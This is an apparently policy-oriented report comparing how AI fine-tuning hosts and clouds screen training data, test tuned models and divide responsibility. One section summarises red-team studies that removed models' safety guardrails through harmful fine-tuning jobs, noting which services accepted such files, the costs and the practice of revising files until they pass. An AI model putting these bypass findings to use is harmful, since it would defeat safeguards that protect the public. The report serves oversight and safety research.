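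The quotation may be out of date. ConductAtlas last verified it on 9 May 2026, but its latest captured version of the terms is dated 10 July. The tracker has also withdrawn some of the clauses it had published from these terms. Another excerpt on ConductAtlas allows Fireworks to suspend or terminate an account "with or without cause". This gives Fireworks ample power to act on misuse, but customers can't learn from it what kind of misuse would lead Fireworks to act.

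### Nebius

Nebius, a Dutch company, lists more bans in the undated terms for its Token Factory platform. It forbids terrorism, illegal hate speech, sexual images of children, military uses, surveillance and biometric processing. Customers also may not use the service in AI systems that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk.

Nebius also reserves the "absolute discretion, to remove, screen, or delete" customers' inputs and outputs without notice. This clause is narrower than Tinker's because Nebius defines inputs as what a customer submits "to prompt the Models" and defines training datasets separately. In a later clause, Nebius limits itself to using customers' datasets "only for the purpose of Fine-Tuning or Distillation" (distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one).

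Read literally, Nebius's right to screen does not cover training data, so Nebius would have to argue that scanning a dataset is part of fine-tuning. Nebius is therefore at level 2 for use-time monitoring but only level 1 for training-data screening. Customers are solely responsible for ensuring that their datasets comply with the law and the terms.

Nebius can delete a tuned model from its service after three days' written notice. It can delete one immediately if the law requires it, or if there are security concerns or a "risk of harm to the Service". Nebius does not list harm to other people as a separate ground, though it can also suspend a customer who violates its terms.

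Before a customer's first payment, Nebius asks for a country of residence, whether the customer is a person or a company, and a tax number if one applies. This is a form of account vetting, but Nebius says it collects the information to apply the right prices and taxes.

Nebius' *Dataset formats for fine-tuning* covers file types, including data already converted to tokens. In its guide to running a job, Nebius tells customers they "can now deploy" the model once they have the final checkpoint. The guide does not mention a safety test between the two steps.

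### The answers side by side

The answers to the four questions are not established for the current tuning services of Baseten, Hugging Face, Replicate and Mistral. This differs from "not stated", which means that a host's own documents cover the subject but omit the answer.

| Host | What is banned? | Is training data screened for content? | Is the tuned model tested for safety? | What follows a violation? | Date |
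|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab (Tinker) | Illegal, fraudulent, hateful, violent or pornographic uses; removing safeguards from its own models | Right reserved | Not stated in its terms | Suspension or termination | Terms: 10 January 2026; model policy: 15 July 2026 |
| Together AI | Obscene or illegal material; encouraging crime | Right to monitor reserved; guide covers only format, size and structure | Not stated | Suspension or termination | Terms: 19 May 2026; guide: undated |
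| Fireworks AI | Illegal, fraudulent, hateful, violent or "objectionable" uses, according to ConductAtlas | Not stated | Not stated | Suspension or termination, even without cause, according to ConductAtlas | Clause on bans: verified 9 May 2026; guides: undated |
| Nebius | Illegal, military, surveillance and biometric uses | Not stated; right to screen covers prompts and answers | Not stated | Deletion of the model; suspension or termination | Undated |
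| Baseten, Hugging Face, Replicate, Mistral | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |

The hosts' scores include general terms of service and Google's does not, so a host at level 2 does not necessarily disclose more than Google, which is at level 0 for screening. The larger gap is between all of these companies and Microsoft, which is at level 4.

### Rules that come with the model

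A customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model on a host's machines often has to follow both the host's rules and the developer's. The developer may list banned uses in the model's licence.

Hosts pass these licences on in different ways. Thinking Machines Lab's customers agree to the licence directly with the developer, and the company states that it is not a party to that agreement. Together AI also makes customers responsible for compliance, and says the model's terms prevail if they conflict with its own. Nebius incorporates the licences into its own agreement, so a customer who breaks the developer's rules also breaks the contract with Nebius and can be suspended. Databricks has written separate terms for the Kimi models, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, and may suspend a customer whom it "reasonably suspects" of violating them.

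Nebius and Databricks have therefore given themselves the power to enforce rules for other developers' models. Neither states in these clauses that it looks for violations.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and sorted their bans into 127 categories. Meta's policy for Llama 2 covered 44 of these categories, while Together AI's terms covered seven. A customer who tuned Llama 2 at Together AI would therefore have been subject to many Meta rules that Together AI did not have. Looking for violations would have been difficult because only Together AI could see the customer, and most of the rules were Meta's. Both companies may have changed their rules since.

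A host with many models would need a different set of filters for each developer's policy. Klyman compared the policies in pairs, counting two as agreeing on a category if both developers banned it or neither did. Amazon distributed models from seven developers at the time, including its own. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories. Amazon could apply the strictest rule in every category to all the models, but it would then enforce bans that most of the developers had not asked for.

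Klyman found "little evidence" that hosts had used the available filtering tools to enforce developers' rules, and reported that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their own policies. These findings are more than two years old, and they show a lack of public information more than a lack of enforcement, since hosts could have been enforcing the rules privately. However, the 2026 terms give outsiders no better evidence that hosts enforce developers' rules.

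Developers of open models banned 24.5 kinds of use on average, compared with 20 for developers of closed ones, but a longer list of bans does not indicate stricter enforcement. Klyman offers several explanations for the difference, including that many open developers share standard licences and that a ban places little burden on a developer with no practical way to enforce it against individual users.

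Licences for open models also face legal doubts, because they generally rely on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Klyman still expects most companies to comply, because their lawyers will want to avoid the risk. The appliance shop will therefore probably follow the licence. The licence is unlikely to deter someone who tunes a model to write scams, because that person is already taking bigger risks.

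Some open models come with no usage rules for hosts to pass on. Mistral banned 38 kinds of use in the terms for its own service, but it released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence without such restrictions. If another company hosts Mixtral, only the host's rules apply. Klyman also cites research that found Hugging Face and GitHub, which distribute models from many developers, struggling to enforce their own policies across thousands of models.

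### Open-weight models at the large clouds

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer both open-weight and closed models. If one of them checks only the closed models, the reason can hardly be a lack of staff or tools.

Microsoft offers the most useful comparison because it documents the strongest checks. Its customization guide lists four open-weight models, but its 2025 safety page and transparency note are about OpenAI's models. Neither document establishes that Microsoft scans the training data for the four open-weight models or tests the results. Ayala reported the rejected file in February 2025, but the post doesn't name the base model, so it doesn't show whether the checks cover open-weight models.

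Microsoft could probably extend the data scan, which runs before training starts, to its open models easily. Testing the finished model might take more adjustment, since an open model may have had weaker refusals than GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning, and Microsoft would have to decide whether to hold it to the same threshold. If Microsoft has left the open models out, the most likely reason is that customers could fine-tune them elsewhere anyway.

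*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, says that Bedrock "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms" to find violations of Amazon's policies or those of the model's developer. This general statement does not distinguish between open and closed models. It goes further than the hosts' statements about licences because it says that Amazon may check for violations of developers' rules. But it is still at level 2, and it concerns activity on Bedrock in general, without specifying whether that includes tuned open-weight models.

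Bedrock also passes on developers' terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers who use Claude, a closed model, to follow Anthropic's usage policy. It is unclear how Amazon handles the licences of open models that customers tune.

Google documents no content check or safety test for tuned Gemini models, so there is no documented safeguard of either kind that it might also apply to other developers' models. Its abuse monitoring page refers to Google's own large language models. As worded, the page does not cover tuned models from other developers, though Google may monitor them under a different policy.

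### Possible reasons for the silence

The hosts may describe no content checks because they don't have any, or they may run checks and leave them out of their guides, as OpenAI does with its data screening. Together AI's list of file statuses and Nebius' path from checkpoint to deployment are consistent with either explanation.

Privacy promises are the best-documented possible reason, at least for Fireworks. The company discards training batches, and Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention* promises not to store prompts or answers for open models unless the customer opts in, though one interface keeps conversations for up to 30 days by default. Businesses with sensitive data may choose Fireworks because of these promises, and a page about scanning their data could put them off. A promise not to store text prevents the company from going back to a suspicious conversation, but the company could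 still run a classifier on the text while it is in memory.

In 2026, OpenAI announced plans for "Private Safety Processing", which it presented as a way to strengthen safeguards while customers keep control of their information. OpenAI also retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero data retention.

Privacy is a weaker explanation at the other hosts. According to Together AI's *Privacy and security*, the company stores prompts and answers by default and may use them to improve its products. Nebius also uses them by default to train small models that speed up its service. Customers of both can opt out, but for those who don't, privacy can't be why the host describes no safety review. Thinking Machines Lab promises not to use customers' content to improve its technology, but reserves the right to monitor it. That promise may prevent the company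 from using the harmful files it finds to train a better classifier.

Hosts might also see little point in checks if customers can download their tuned models, as Thinking Machines Lab and Together AI both allow. Downloads are a reason to invest less in monitoring use, but not to skip checks before the download. None of the hosts gives this explanation in its terms, so there is no evidence that downloads account for the hosts' silence about checks.

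A small staff is a weak explanation for Fireworks, though it may be a better one for smaller hosts. Fireworks had 304 employees and $1.8 billion in funding as of August, according to a Contrary Research profile (Bordeaux, 2026). A company of that size might struggle to have people read flagged files and handle appeals, but it could afford an automatic scan, and Klyman notes that filtering tools are publicly available.

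These documents contain no evidence that hosts are silent about their safeguards for fear of helping attackers. A host could say that it scans every file without revealing its categories or thresholds, and Microsoft publishes its categories anyway.

Legal caution seems to me a likelier explanation than staffing or fear of attackers, though it is also an inference.

The hosts' wording is consistent with an effort to limit liability. Thinking Machines Lab reserves a right without an obligation, requires customers to cover losses from claims over their fine-tuning, and generally caps its own liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. Nebius disclaims responsibility for what tuned models produce. Klyman argues that acceptable-use policies in general shift responsibility from companies to users. A host that published "we scan every training file" would take back some of that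 responsibility, and a victim's lawyer could quote the statement if a harmful file got through.

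## How do cloud providers divide responsibility with their customers?

Cloud companies have long shared responsibility for security with their customers. The provider protects the data centres and machines, and the customer protects what it runs on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now describe responsibility for AI in similar terms. When customers fine-tune a model, Amazon and Google leave most of the checking to them, while Microsoft also checks the training data and the tuned model.

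### From secure servers to safe models

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the company responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one machine among many customers. A customer who rents a virtual server must install its security updates and set up its firewall. A customer who only stores files leaves the operating system to AWS but still decides who may open the files.

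AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), a service card for one of Amazon's models, states that "Safety is a shared responsibility between AWS and our customers." Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* says the same of the "mitigation of AI risks". Google Cloud applies the idea more narrowly, to security on its AI platform, and the duties it lists there concern matters such as access controls and software updates, not a model's output.

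Microsoft divides responsibility according to how much the customer builds. It runs nearly everything in a finished product such as its Copilot assistant, but treats fine-tuning as a middle case. In one passage, Microsoft shares responsibility with the customer for "model design, tuning, and integration". In another, customers "own" the design and implementation of models, including fine-tuning. Microsoft's general rule that responsibility usually lies with whoever performs the task doesn't settle who is responsible for fine-tuning, because the customer chooses the examples and Microsoft runs the training.

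### Who is responsible for what

All three companies leave the lawfulness of training data to the customer. In its service terms of 11 May, AWS (2026) requires customers to obtain any consent needed to process personal data and to follow the laws that apply to their use of AI. AWS will defend customers against intellectual-property claims over the output of several Nova models, except when the infringement would not have happened without the customer's fine-tuning. Microsoft's code of conduct from April 2025 gives customers "sole responsibility" for having the rights to the material they submit. Google tells customers to comply with the laws that apply to their own uses and does not mention tuning data.

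If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or AWS policies, it can give the customer two business days to remove the content. It can remove illegal content without warning. But its terms don't commit it to looking for such content.

AWS also makes customers responsible for testing the models they customize. It says in the Nova card that it uses a "robust adaptation method" to limit how much tuning weakens the model's safeguards. Amazon is the only one of the closed-model vendors to describe a safety measure that acts during training. AWS doesn't name the method or publish results for it, and it warns that parts of the card do not apply to models customized through SageMaker AI, another AWS service.

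AWS's Bedrock contract may even discourage it from testing tuned models. AWS promises not to access a customer's tuned model "except as necessary to maintain or provide" the service, or to comply with the law. Read narrowly, this promise rules out safety tests the customer has not requested, though AWS could argue that testing is part of providing the service.

Microsoft requires customers to test their applications "thoroughly, continuously", and it runs its own test on tuned OpenAI models before customers can deploy them. Google Cloud advises developers to "understand and test their models", but does not single out tuned models.

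Providers and customers share responsibility for filtering a deployed model more evenly. Microsoft requires customers to put "strong technical controls" on their applications' inputs and outputs, and it supplies its own filter. AWS filters prompts and answers for the standard Nova 2 Lite, but makes customers who customize the model responsible for "appropriate guardrails". AWS intends the built-in guardrails only for the 15 languages it has optimized the model for, although the model supports more than 200. Google always blocks some content, including sexual images of children. In an undated post, Google Cloud said its filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content were off by default. Customers can set the blocking thresholds, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

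Microsoft has the clearest rules on reporting. Its customers must give users a way to report abuse and must respond reasonably to reports. Microsoft also asks customers to tell it "immediately" about suspected abuse of its AI services. AWS recommends a feedback channel where appropriate but doesn't require one. On Bedrock, as with Nova Forge, AWS may question customers about possible violations and suspend those who don't reply. Google asks customers to monitor their applications for security incidents and report them "as necessary". In a general guide to cloud security, Google Cloud says that each side's duties in handling incidents "aren't easily defined".

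### A support bot that insults its users

Suppose the appliance shop tunes a support bot on old chat logs, including some in which angry customers swear at the staff and a few in which the staff swear back. The shop puts the bot online, and it calls a user an idiot for not reading the manual. The table shows who had agreed to detect the problem at each step.

| Step | Amazon (Nova on Bedrock) | Microsoft (OpenAI models) | Google (Gemini) |
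|---|---|---|---|
| The shop collects the logs | The shop | The shop | The shop |
| The shop submits them for training | No one besides the shop | Microsoft, if the abuse falls within its four harm categories | No one besides the shop |
| Training runs | No one, though AWS tries to preserve the model's safeguards | No one | No one |
| The tuned model is ready | The shop | Microsoft, in the same four categories; the shop for anything else | The shop, on Google's advice |
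| The bot insults a user | The shop; AWS "may" detect it | The shop and Microsoft's filter | The shop, if it turns on the harassment filter |
| The user complains | The shop, if it has a feedback channel | The shop, which must have a channel | The shop |

Microsoft has promised the most, but even its checks could miss this bot. A threat or a racial slur in the logs should count as violence or hate and might stop the fine-tuning job, but "You idiot" might get through unless Microsoft's definition of hate covers ordinary rudeness. Microsoft tests the finished model for the same categories, so an insult that passes the first check could easily pass the second.

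The standard Nova model would probably be polite. *Responsible use*, AWS's guide to the first generation of Nova models, lists insults and profanity among the content the company tries to moderate. Training on the logs could make the model rude, and the only tests AWS has asked anyone to run after that are the shop's own. AWS's monitoring may not help much, because it looks for customers who break the rules. The rules ban using AWS's AI services to harass people (AWS, 2025), but a shop whose bot is rude by accident is hardly doing that.

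Google offers a filter that covers harassment, but the shop has to know about it and switch it on. If the bot insults someone anyway, the shop might not consider this a "security incident" that it should report to Google.

In all three clouds, the user's complaint goes to the shop, and none of the companies promises in these documents to retest the model afterward.

### The case for relying on customers

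Customers know what their data means and what they want the model to do. In this kind of tuning, a model usually learns to imitate the replies, not the messages that prompted them. For the shop, a log in which a shopper swears and an employee stays calm is therefore useful training data, while one in which the employee swears back is harmful. A scan for abuse could reject both, but the shop can tell them apart by reading them.

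Whether an output is acceptable also depends on the application's purpose. An insult is a fault in a support bot but might be intended in a comedy bot. AWS argues in the Nova card that the customer is "best positioned to know which prompts and responses" represent its use. AWS makes this argument about a model's overall effectiveness, but it applies equally to unwanted insults.

Microsoft's code of conduct lets customers use otherwise prohibited content to train or fine-tune safety systems. But Microsoft mentions no such exception for its automatic data check, so the check might still block a job like Ayala's rejected classifier, even if the code of conduct allows it.

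ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, calls the cloud model a "highly relevant blueprint" for deciding who is accountable when AI goes wrong. A clear division of responsibility can at least stop each side from assuming the other has done the testing. Leaving testing to the customer also protects privacy, since the provider then has less reason to look at the customer's data or model.

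### The case against

Customers who intend misuse will not police themselves. Someone tuning a model to write scams already knows what the data contains and does not want the model to pass safety tests. When Microsoft introduced GPT-4 fine-tuning, it said it wanted to stop "bad actors" from adapting powerful models, and it presented its checks on data and models as extra steps against harmful content.

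Cloud security depends less on customers' good intentions than fine-tuning safety does, because a careless cloud customer usually suffers from its own mistakes. If a shop leaves its firewall open, thieves may steal its records, so it has a reason to close it. But if the shop tunes a model to write scams, other people lose their money. Contracts can restore part of the incentive for honest customers. AWS, for example, does not cover infringement that a customer's tuning caused.

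Careful customers can also fail, and Google says in its general guide that most cloud security breaches result directly from misconfiguration. It says that shared responsibility "stops short" of giving customers better security and prefers "shared fate", in which it also provides secure default settings, guidance and access to insurance. Customers who build and train their own AI models still take on a large part of the process and its responsibilities, according to Google Cloud, which offers them tools and best practices.

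Customers also don't always have what they need to test a model well. AWS reports that Nova 2 Lite gave safe answers to more than 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The prompts are proprietary, so the shop can't run the same test on its tuned version to check for a drop. AWS sells evaluation tools, but the shop would have to choose its own prompts. Microsoft recommends that only organizations with "deep expertise" build custom models. A small shop would lack that expertise, though it is unclear whether the recommendation covers fine-tuning.

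The people a model harms may also have no contract with anyone. Microsoft passes on terms from Black Forest Labs, an image-model developer, that assign responsibility for outputs "as between Customer and Black Forest Labs". Those terms determine which of the two companies bears a cost, but not what either owes someone outside the contract. AWS goes further in its responsible AI policy, telling customers that "You and your end users are responsible for all decisions made". The user whom the bot insulted is an end user of the shop and may never have heard of AWS.

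These objections are a reason for providers to run their own checks while keeping customers responsible for theirs. Only the shop can say what its logs are for, but a provider can run the same test on every tuned model, including models whose owners would prefer not to test them.

AWS already takes on more of the monitoring for some models. On Bedrock, it keeps all prompts and answers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with limited exceptions, so automated systems can check them for abuse. AWS employees may review what its classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged material. It lists no similar arrangement for Nova. This monitoring covers use, not tuning, but it shows that a provider can choose how much responsibility to take on for each model.

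### What the division leaves undisclosed

A requirement that customers test their models doesn't show whether the provider tests them too. The clearest example is AWS, which tells customers who tune Nova to test the result and add guardrails but doesn't say in its documents whether it also tests the tuned models. This puts AWS at level 0 for tuned-model evaluation on the disclosure scale.

AWS does better on the other checks. Its adaptation method puts it at level 3 for limits during training. Its contract requires customers to supply materials related to their content if AWS makes a reasonable request for them in order to verify compliance, which amounts to level 2 for training-data screening. Use-time monitoring on Bedrock stays at level 2. AWS states in the Nova card that the service "implements" automated abuse detection, but its contract, which customers could hold it to, uses the weaker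 phrase "may use".

Microsoft's overview of shared responsibility, by contrast, understates what the company does. It lists abuse detection and other safety systems among Microsoft's duties, but omits the data scan and model test described on Microsoft's fine-tuning page. Readers could conclude from the overview that only the customer checks a tuned model, which is wrong for at least some OpenAI models. The same conclusion might be right for Amazon or Google, but their lists of customer duties aren't enough to confirm it.

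## What have outside tests of these services shown?

Outside researchers have used fine-tuning services from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab to remove models' safeguards. OpenAI and Amazon blocked some other attempts, and OpenAI customers complain that it also rejects harmless files. This evidence, most of it from 2025, comes from red-team studies, in which researchers play the attacker, and from posts on customer forums. Nobody appears to have published a test that sends the same harmful and harmless files to several providers and counts each provider's mistakes.

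### FAR.AI's test of three vendors

FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in California, has come closest to comparing these services. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five OpenAI models, three of Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. They used the same commercial services that ordinary customers use: OpenAI's own platform, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock. They report that OpenAI and Bedrock moderated the training data and Vertex AI did not, but they removed the safeguards at all three.

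For *Illusory Safety*, FAR.AI's interim report from February 2025, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues sent each tuned model 60 harmful requests. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible to someone with bad intentions). They reported that the highest score before tuning was 6% and that every score after tuning was above 80%. The scoring rewards specific, convincing answers but doesn't check whether they are correct. The tuned models had clearly stopped refusing, but how much they would have helped a competent criminal is less certain.

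FAR.AI's finding about Vertex AI is stronger than most evidence of this kind because the service accepted files made up entirely of harmful examples, which even a crude filter should have caught. Google's tuning guide doesn't mention any screening either. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) name Google among the companies that filter training data, but they didn't test its service. Murphy and colleagues say the Gemini API, another way to reach Google's models, behaves quite differently, so FAR.AI's finding may not hold there.

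The test also fills a gap in what Amazon has disclosed about tuning Claude on Bedrock. It shows that customers' training data was screened there in 2025, though either Amazon or Anthropic could have done the screening. OpenAI accepted both of the main kinds of file that the researchers tried at the two companies, while Bedrock accepted only one. Bedrock may therefore have been stricter, but two kinds of file are too few to rank the companies.

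The researchers received the harmful answers, so any monitoring the vendors ran during use did not block them. FAR.AI's interim report says developers "barely seem to be even trying", because a simple filter on the answers would have stopped these attacks.

Murphy and colleagues also found that some checks had improved, as attacks published in 2023 no longer worked against the moderated services. Those attacks probably include the ten-example experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo in Stanford HAI's policy brief, so the experiment's cost of under $0.20 no longer applies. In 2025, a fine-tuning job on a closed model cost FAR.AI about $50 and took 1.5 to 4 hours. FAR.AI shared its findings with "some affected companies" before publication, but it doesn't name them or report how they responded.

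### What other researchers got through

In February 2025, Kazdan and colleagues reported that OpenAI had blocked a plainly harmful fine-tuning file but accepted another. After training on the accepted file, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of a set of harmful requests, up from 9%. Bedrock accepted a similar file for Claude 3 Haiku, and that model's rate rose from 1% to 72%. OpenAI paid the researchers a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a security flaw, but they mention no response from Amazon or Anthropic. Chris Cundy worked on both this paper and FAR.AI's interim report, so the two are not fully independent.

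In October 2025, *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* reported that OpenAI had blocked the researchers' early training files but accepted later ones for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller version of each. The tuned models passed OpenAI's safety evaluation. Each run cost about $6. The researchers planned to tell OpenAI after publication, so the paper contains no response from the company.

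These studies conflict on how OpenAI's data check works. According to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, OpenAI rejects the whole job if it flags a single example. But OpenAI's error message refers to "too many examples", and FAR.AI's results also suggest that OpenAI tolerates a few. OpenAI may have changed its rule between the two studies, or it may be stricter about some kinds of harm. The researchers may also have inferred the rule incorrectly, since they could see only whether a job went ahead. A customer with one harmful example in its data therefore still can't tell whether OpenAI would reject the job.

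### Tests with harmless data

A few researchers have also fine-tuned OpenAI's models on ordinary data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes tuning GPT-4o mini on two public datasets of everyday instructions. OpenAI accepted both, and the job log showed a safety evaluation. The tuned models were less harmful than the original, while the open models in the same study became more harmful after tuning. Kazdan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers fell from 9% to 4% after they trained it on an ordinary dataset.

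OpenAI may therefore have a safeguard that its fine-tuning guide doesn't describe. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly than the originals. That is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's experience, unless the moderation catches only some kinds of answer. OpenAI might instead preserve refusals during training, perhaps by adding its own examples. Either would explain the results, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

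OpenAI accepted all three harmless datasets, but this is very weak evidence that it rarely rejects harmless data. If it rejected half of all harmless datasets, it would still accept all three one time in eight.

### What customers report

Customers on OpenAI's forum describe many rejections they consider wrong. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who studies political debate reports that OpenAI blocked a file for GPT-4o mini, although the same task had worked with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's support staff advised removing problematic examples and checking the data beforehand with the company's public moderation tool. The academic objected that removing examples would make the tuned model impossible to compare with others. OpenAI then rejected SemEval 2018 too, a public collection of tweets that researchers use to test whether a model can recognize political positions.

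Checking training data beforehand didn't help much. One customer removed the 17 of 900 examples that OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged, but OpenAI still blocked the rest. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer deleted every example flagged in any category, and OpenAI still rejected the remaining 6% of the data.

The public tool seems to be a poor guide to what OpenAI will accept. Kazdan and colleagues found that it flagged only 60% of a set of requests that were nearly all harmful, but also flagged about 10% of the ordinary dataset that OpenAI accepted for training. OpenAI also blocks files intended to produce outputs that break its rules. It could judge this from the file as a whole, so a file might fail even if every line in it passes.

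Other customers complain about the test of the finished model. One spent $500 training a model to write a small programming language, and OpenAI then flagged the model for harassment, according to *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*. The customer says this had happened several times before on $5 jobs. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, another customer says OpenAI rejected their training data for a therapy assistant and they could find no way to appeal.

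The clearest sign of an error at this stage is still the dataset that passed and later failed. A forum reply then announced a fix, but its writer refers to OpenAI in the third person and may not work there. When a customer in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* asked for release notes about the fix, they were told there was "no further information".

Another customer in that thread still had failures after the fix, but these happened because the safety test crashed. *`refusals_v3` moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* describes three more crashes of the same test, on two base models. A job can therefore fail even if the model was not found unsafe, and anyone counting rejections would have to separate them from crashes.

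Microsoft's customers have similar complaints. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reports that Microsoft rejected a GPT-4o fine-tuning file for violent content, although OpenAI's public moderation tool had not flagged it. This is less surprising than the complaints about OpenAI, since Microsoft runs its own check and there is no obvious reason for its results to match those of another company's tool.

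### How far to trust these reports

The forum posts are fairly good evidence that customers can't predict whether OpenAI will accept a file. The academic's second attempt is the most useful case because anyone can look up the SemEval tweets. The tweets contain crude language, so OpenAI may have applied its rules correctly, but the job was for legitimate research.

The posts can't show how often OpenAI makes mistakes, because customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post and OpenAI doesn't say in its guide how many jobs it runs. Most of the customers who posted also didn't share their data for others to check.

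Some of the reports are careless or repeated. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the customer first says the public tool flagged nothing, then says it flagged "hardly anything". The story of 17 examples out of 900 appears in identical words in two threads, so a count of complaints would include that customer twice.

The studies and the complaints suggest that OpenAI's screening was too strict for some honest customers and too weak to stop determined attackers. A researcher playing the attacker can keep changing a file until it passes, but the academic could have done that only by damaging the dataset.

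### Why these studies do not amount to an audit

Red teams want to find out whether an attack can succeed, and a team whose attacks all fail has little to publish. The October 2025 paper mentions that OpenAI blocked some early attempts but doesn't say how many. A check that fails on the third attempt is much weaker than one that fails on the 300th, so readers can't tell from the paper how strong OpenAI's check was. An audit would report the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

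The studies also provide almost no information about false positives. For example, Bedrock flagged a collection of book excerpts that FAR.AI's researchers considered harmless. The flag could have been a mistake, or the excerpts could have contained sex or violence, as fiction often does. The researchers switched to other data instead of finding out, which made sense for their purpose.

FAR.AI used different files for different vendors in its main experiments because it aimed to break each service, not rank them. A higher score for one model could therefore reflect a weaker check, a more suitable file or a model that learns faster.

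The results also go out of date quickly. The newest Google model FAR.AI tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash, but customers can now tune Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI is closing the platform that most of these researchers tested. Microsoft's service will largely replace it, and none of them tested that service.

| Service | Attempts to remove safeguards | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some blocked, some accepted (2025) | Customers report many; no measured rate |
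| Google Vertex AI | Accepted (2025) | Not measured |
| Amazon Bedrock (Claude 3 Haiku) | Some blocked, some accepted (2025) | One possible case (2025) |
| Microsoft Foundry | No test found | Customers report possible cases (2024, 2025) |
| Tinker | Accepted (2026) | Not measured |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI, Nebius, Baseten, Hugging Face, Replicate, Mistral | No test found | Not measured |

### The missing tests of open-weight hosts

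Only one of these studies, *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, May 2026), tested an open-weight host. It reported that Tinker had accepted jobs that removed the safeguards of two open models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 120B, in an attack that cost less than $2. The researchers then sent each model 50 harmful requests, ten times each. In the most successful runs, both models gave at least one harmful answer to every request.

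The researchers don't mention any block, warning or reply from Thinking Machines Lab in their account of the experiment. This is consistent with the company's terms, in which it doesn't promise any monitoring. But the jobs were very small, so they are weak evidence of how Tinker would treat a large file of plainly harmful text. The researchers were also studying a weakness in a training technique, and they used Tinker to see whether their results carried over to a commercial service, not to test its screening.

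Thinking Machines Lab had four outside organizations, including FAR.AI, test its Inkling model before release, according to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. They looked for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards in the model, not for gaps in Tinker's checks on customers. The company argues that the provider of a service like Tinker "can monitor usage, maintain guardrails, and revoke access", which describes what such a provider could do, not what Tinker does. In August 2026 the company also offered researchers up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests topics such as classifiers for hazardous data and safeguards that survive further tuning. It does not list testing Tinker's own checks, though the company says that the list is incomplete and that it wants to hear about other projects.

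Research on open models usually leaves out hosts. *TamperBench* (2026) tests how well models withstand harmful tuning and other tampering, regardless of who runs the training. FAR.AI's experiments on open models also measured the models and didn't test any host's checks. These studies therefore don't show which hosts would train a model on harmful data. Li and colleagues' survey doesn't either, because it organizes attacks by type and tuning stage, not by the company that accepted or blocked them.

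Ten searches of a large archive of research papers and one general web search found no study that sent the same harmful files to several open-weight hosts and reported which hosts accepted them. They also found no individual test of Together AI, Fireworks AI or Nebius. The searches did not cover news reports, and a host may have commissioned a private test. The current public evidence on whether open-weight hosts accept harmful training data consists of a few small jobs on Tinker.

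## Do providers publish figures on fine-tuning misuse?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all publish some enforcement figures, such as how many accounts they closed or how many reports they sent to child-protection bodies. None of their headline figures has a category for fine-tuning, so they don't show how many tuning jobs a company rejected, how many tuned models it blocked or how often it was wrong. Forum posts and red-team studies don't supply those numbers either.

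It is not established whether Google, Hugging Face or the other open-weight hosts publish enforcement figures.

### What the companies count

Anthropic reports by far the most account bans, with 11.4 million from January to June 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals (Anthropic, 2026). The bans cover breaches of its usage policy, consumer and commercial terms, and regional access rules. Anthropic doesn't break down the total by reason or product.

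Anthropic divides its 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) by detection method. Most came from hash matching, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images not yet in any database. Anthropic says this detection runs on its "first-party services". Customers tuned Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock, so Anthropic's figures might not include files rejected there.

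OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months but gives no count of closed accounts and no breakdown of the reports by product. There are probably fewer offenders than reports, because OpenAI explains in its notes to the early 2025 figures that it may report the same user or image more than once and that it counts follow-up reports.

OpenAI also reports on content moderation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires such reports from many online services. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* limits the figures to ChatGPT, its search function, customized chatbots called GPTs, the Sora 1 video generator and OpenAI's developer forum. The list omits the platform on which customers fine-tune models, so the figures would not include rejected training files.

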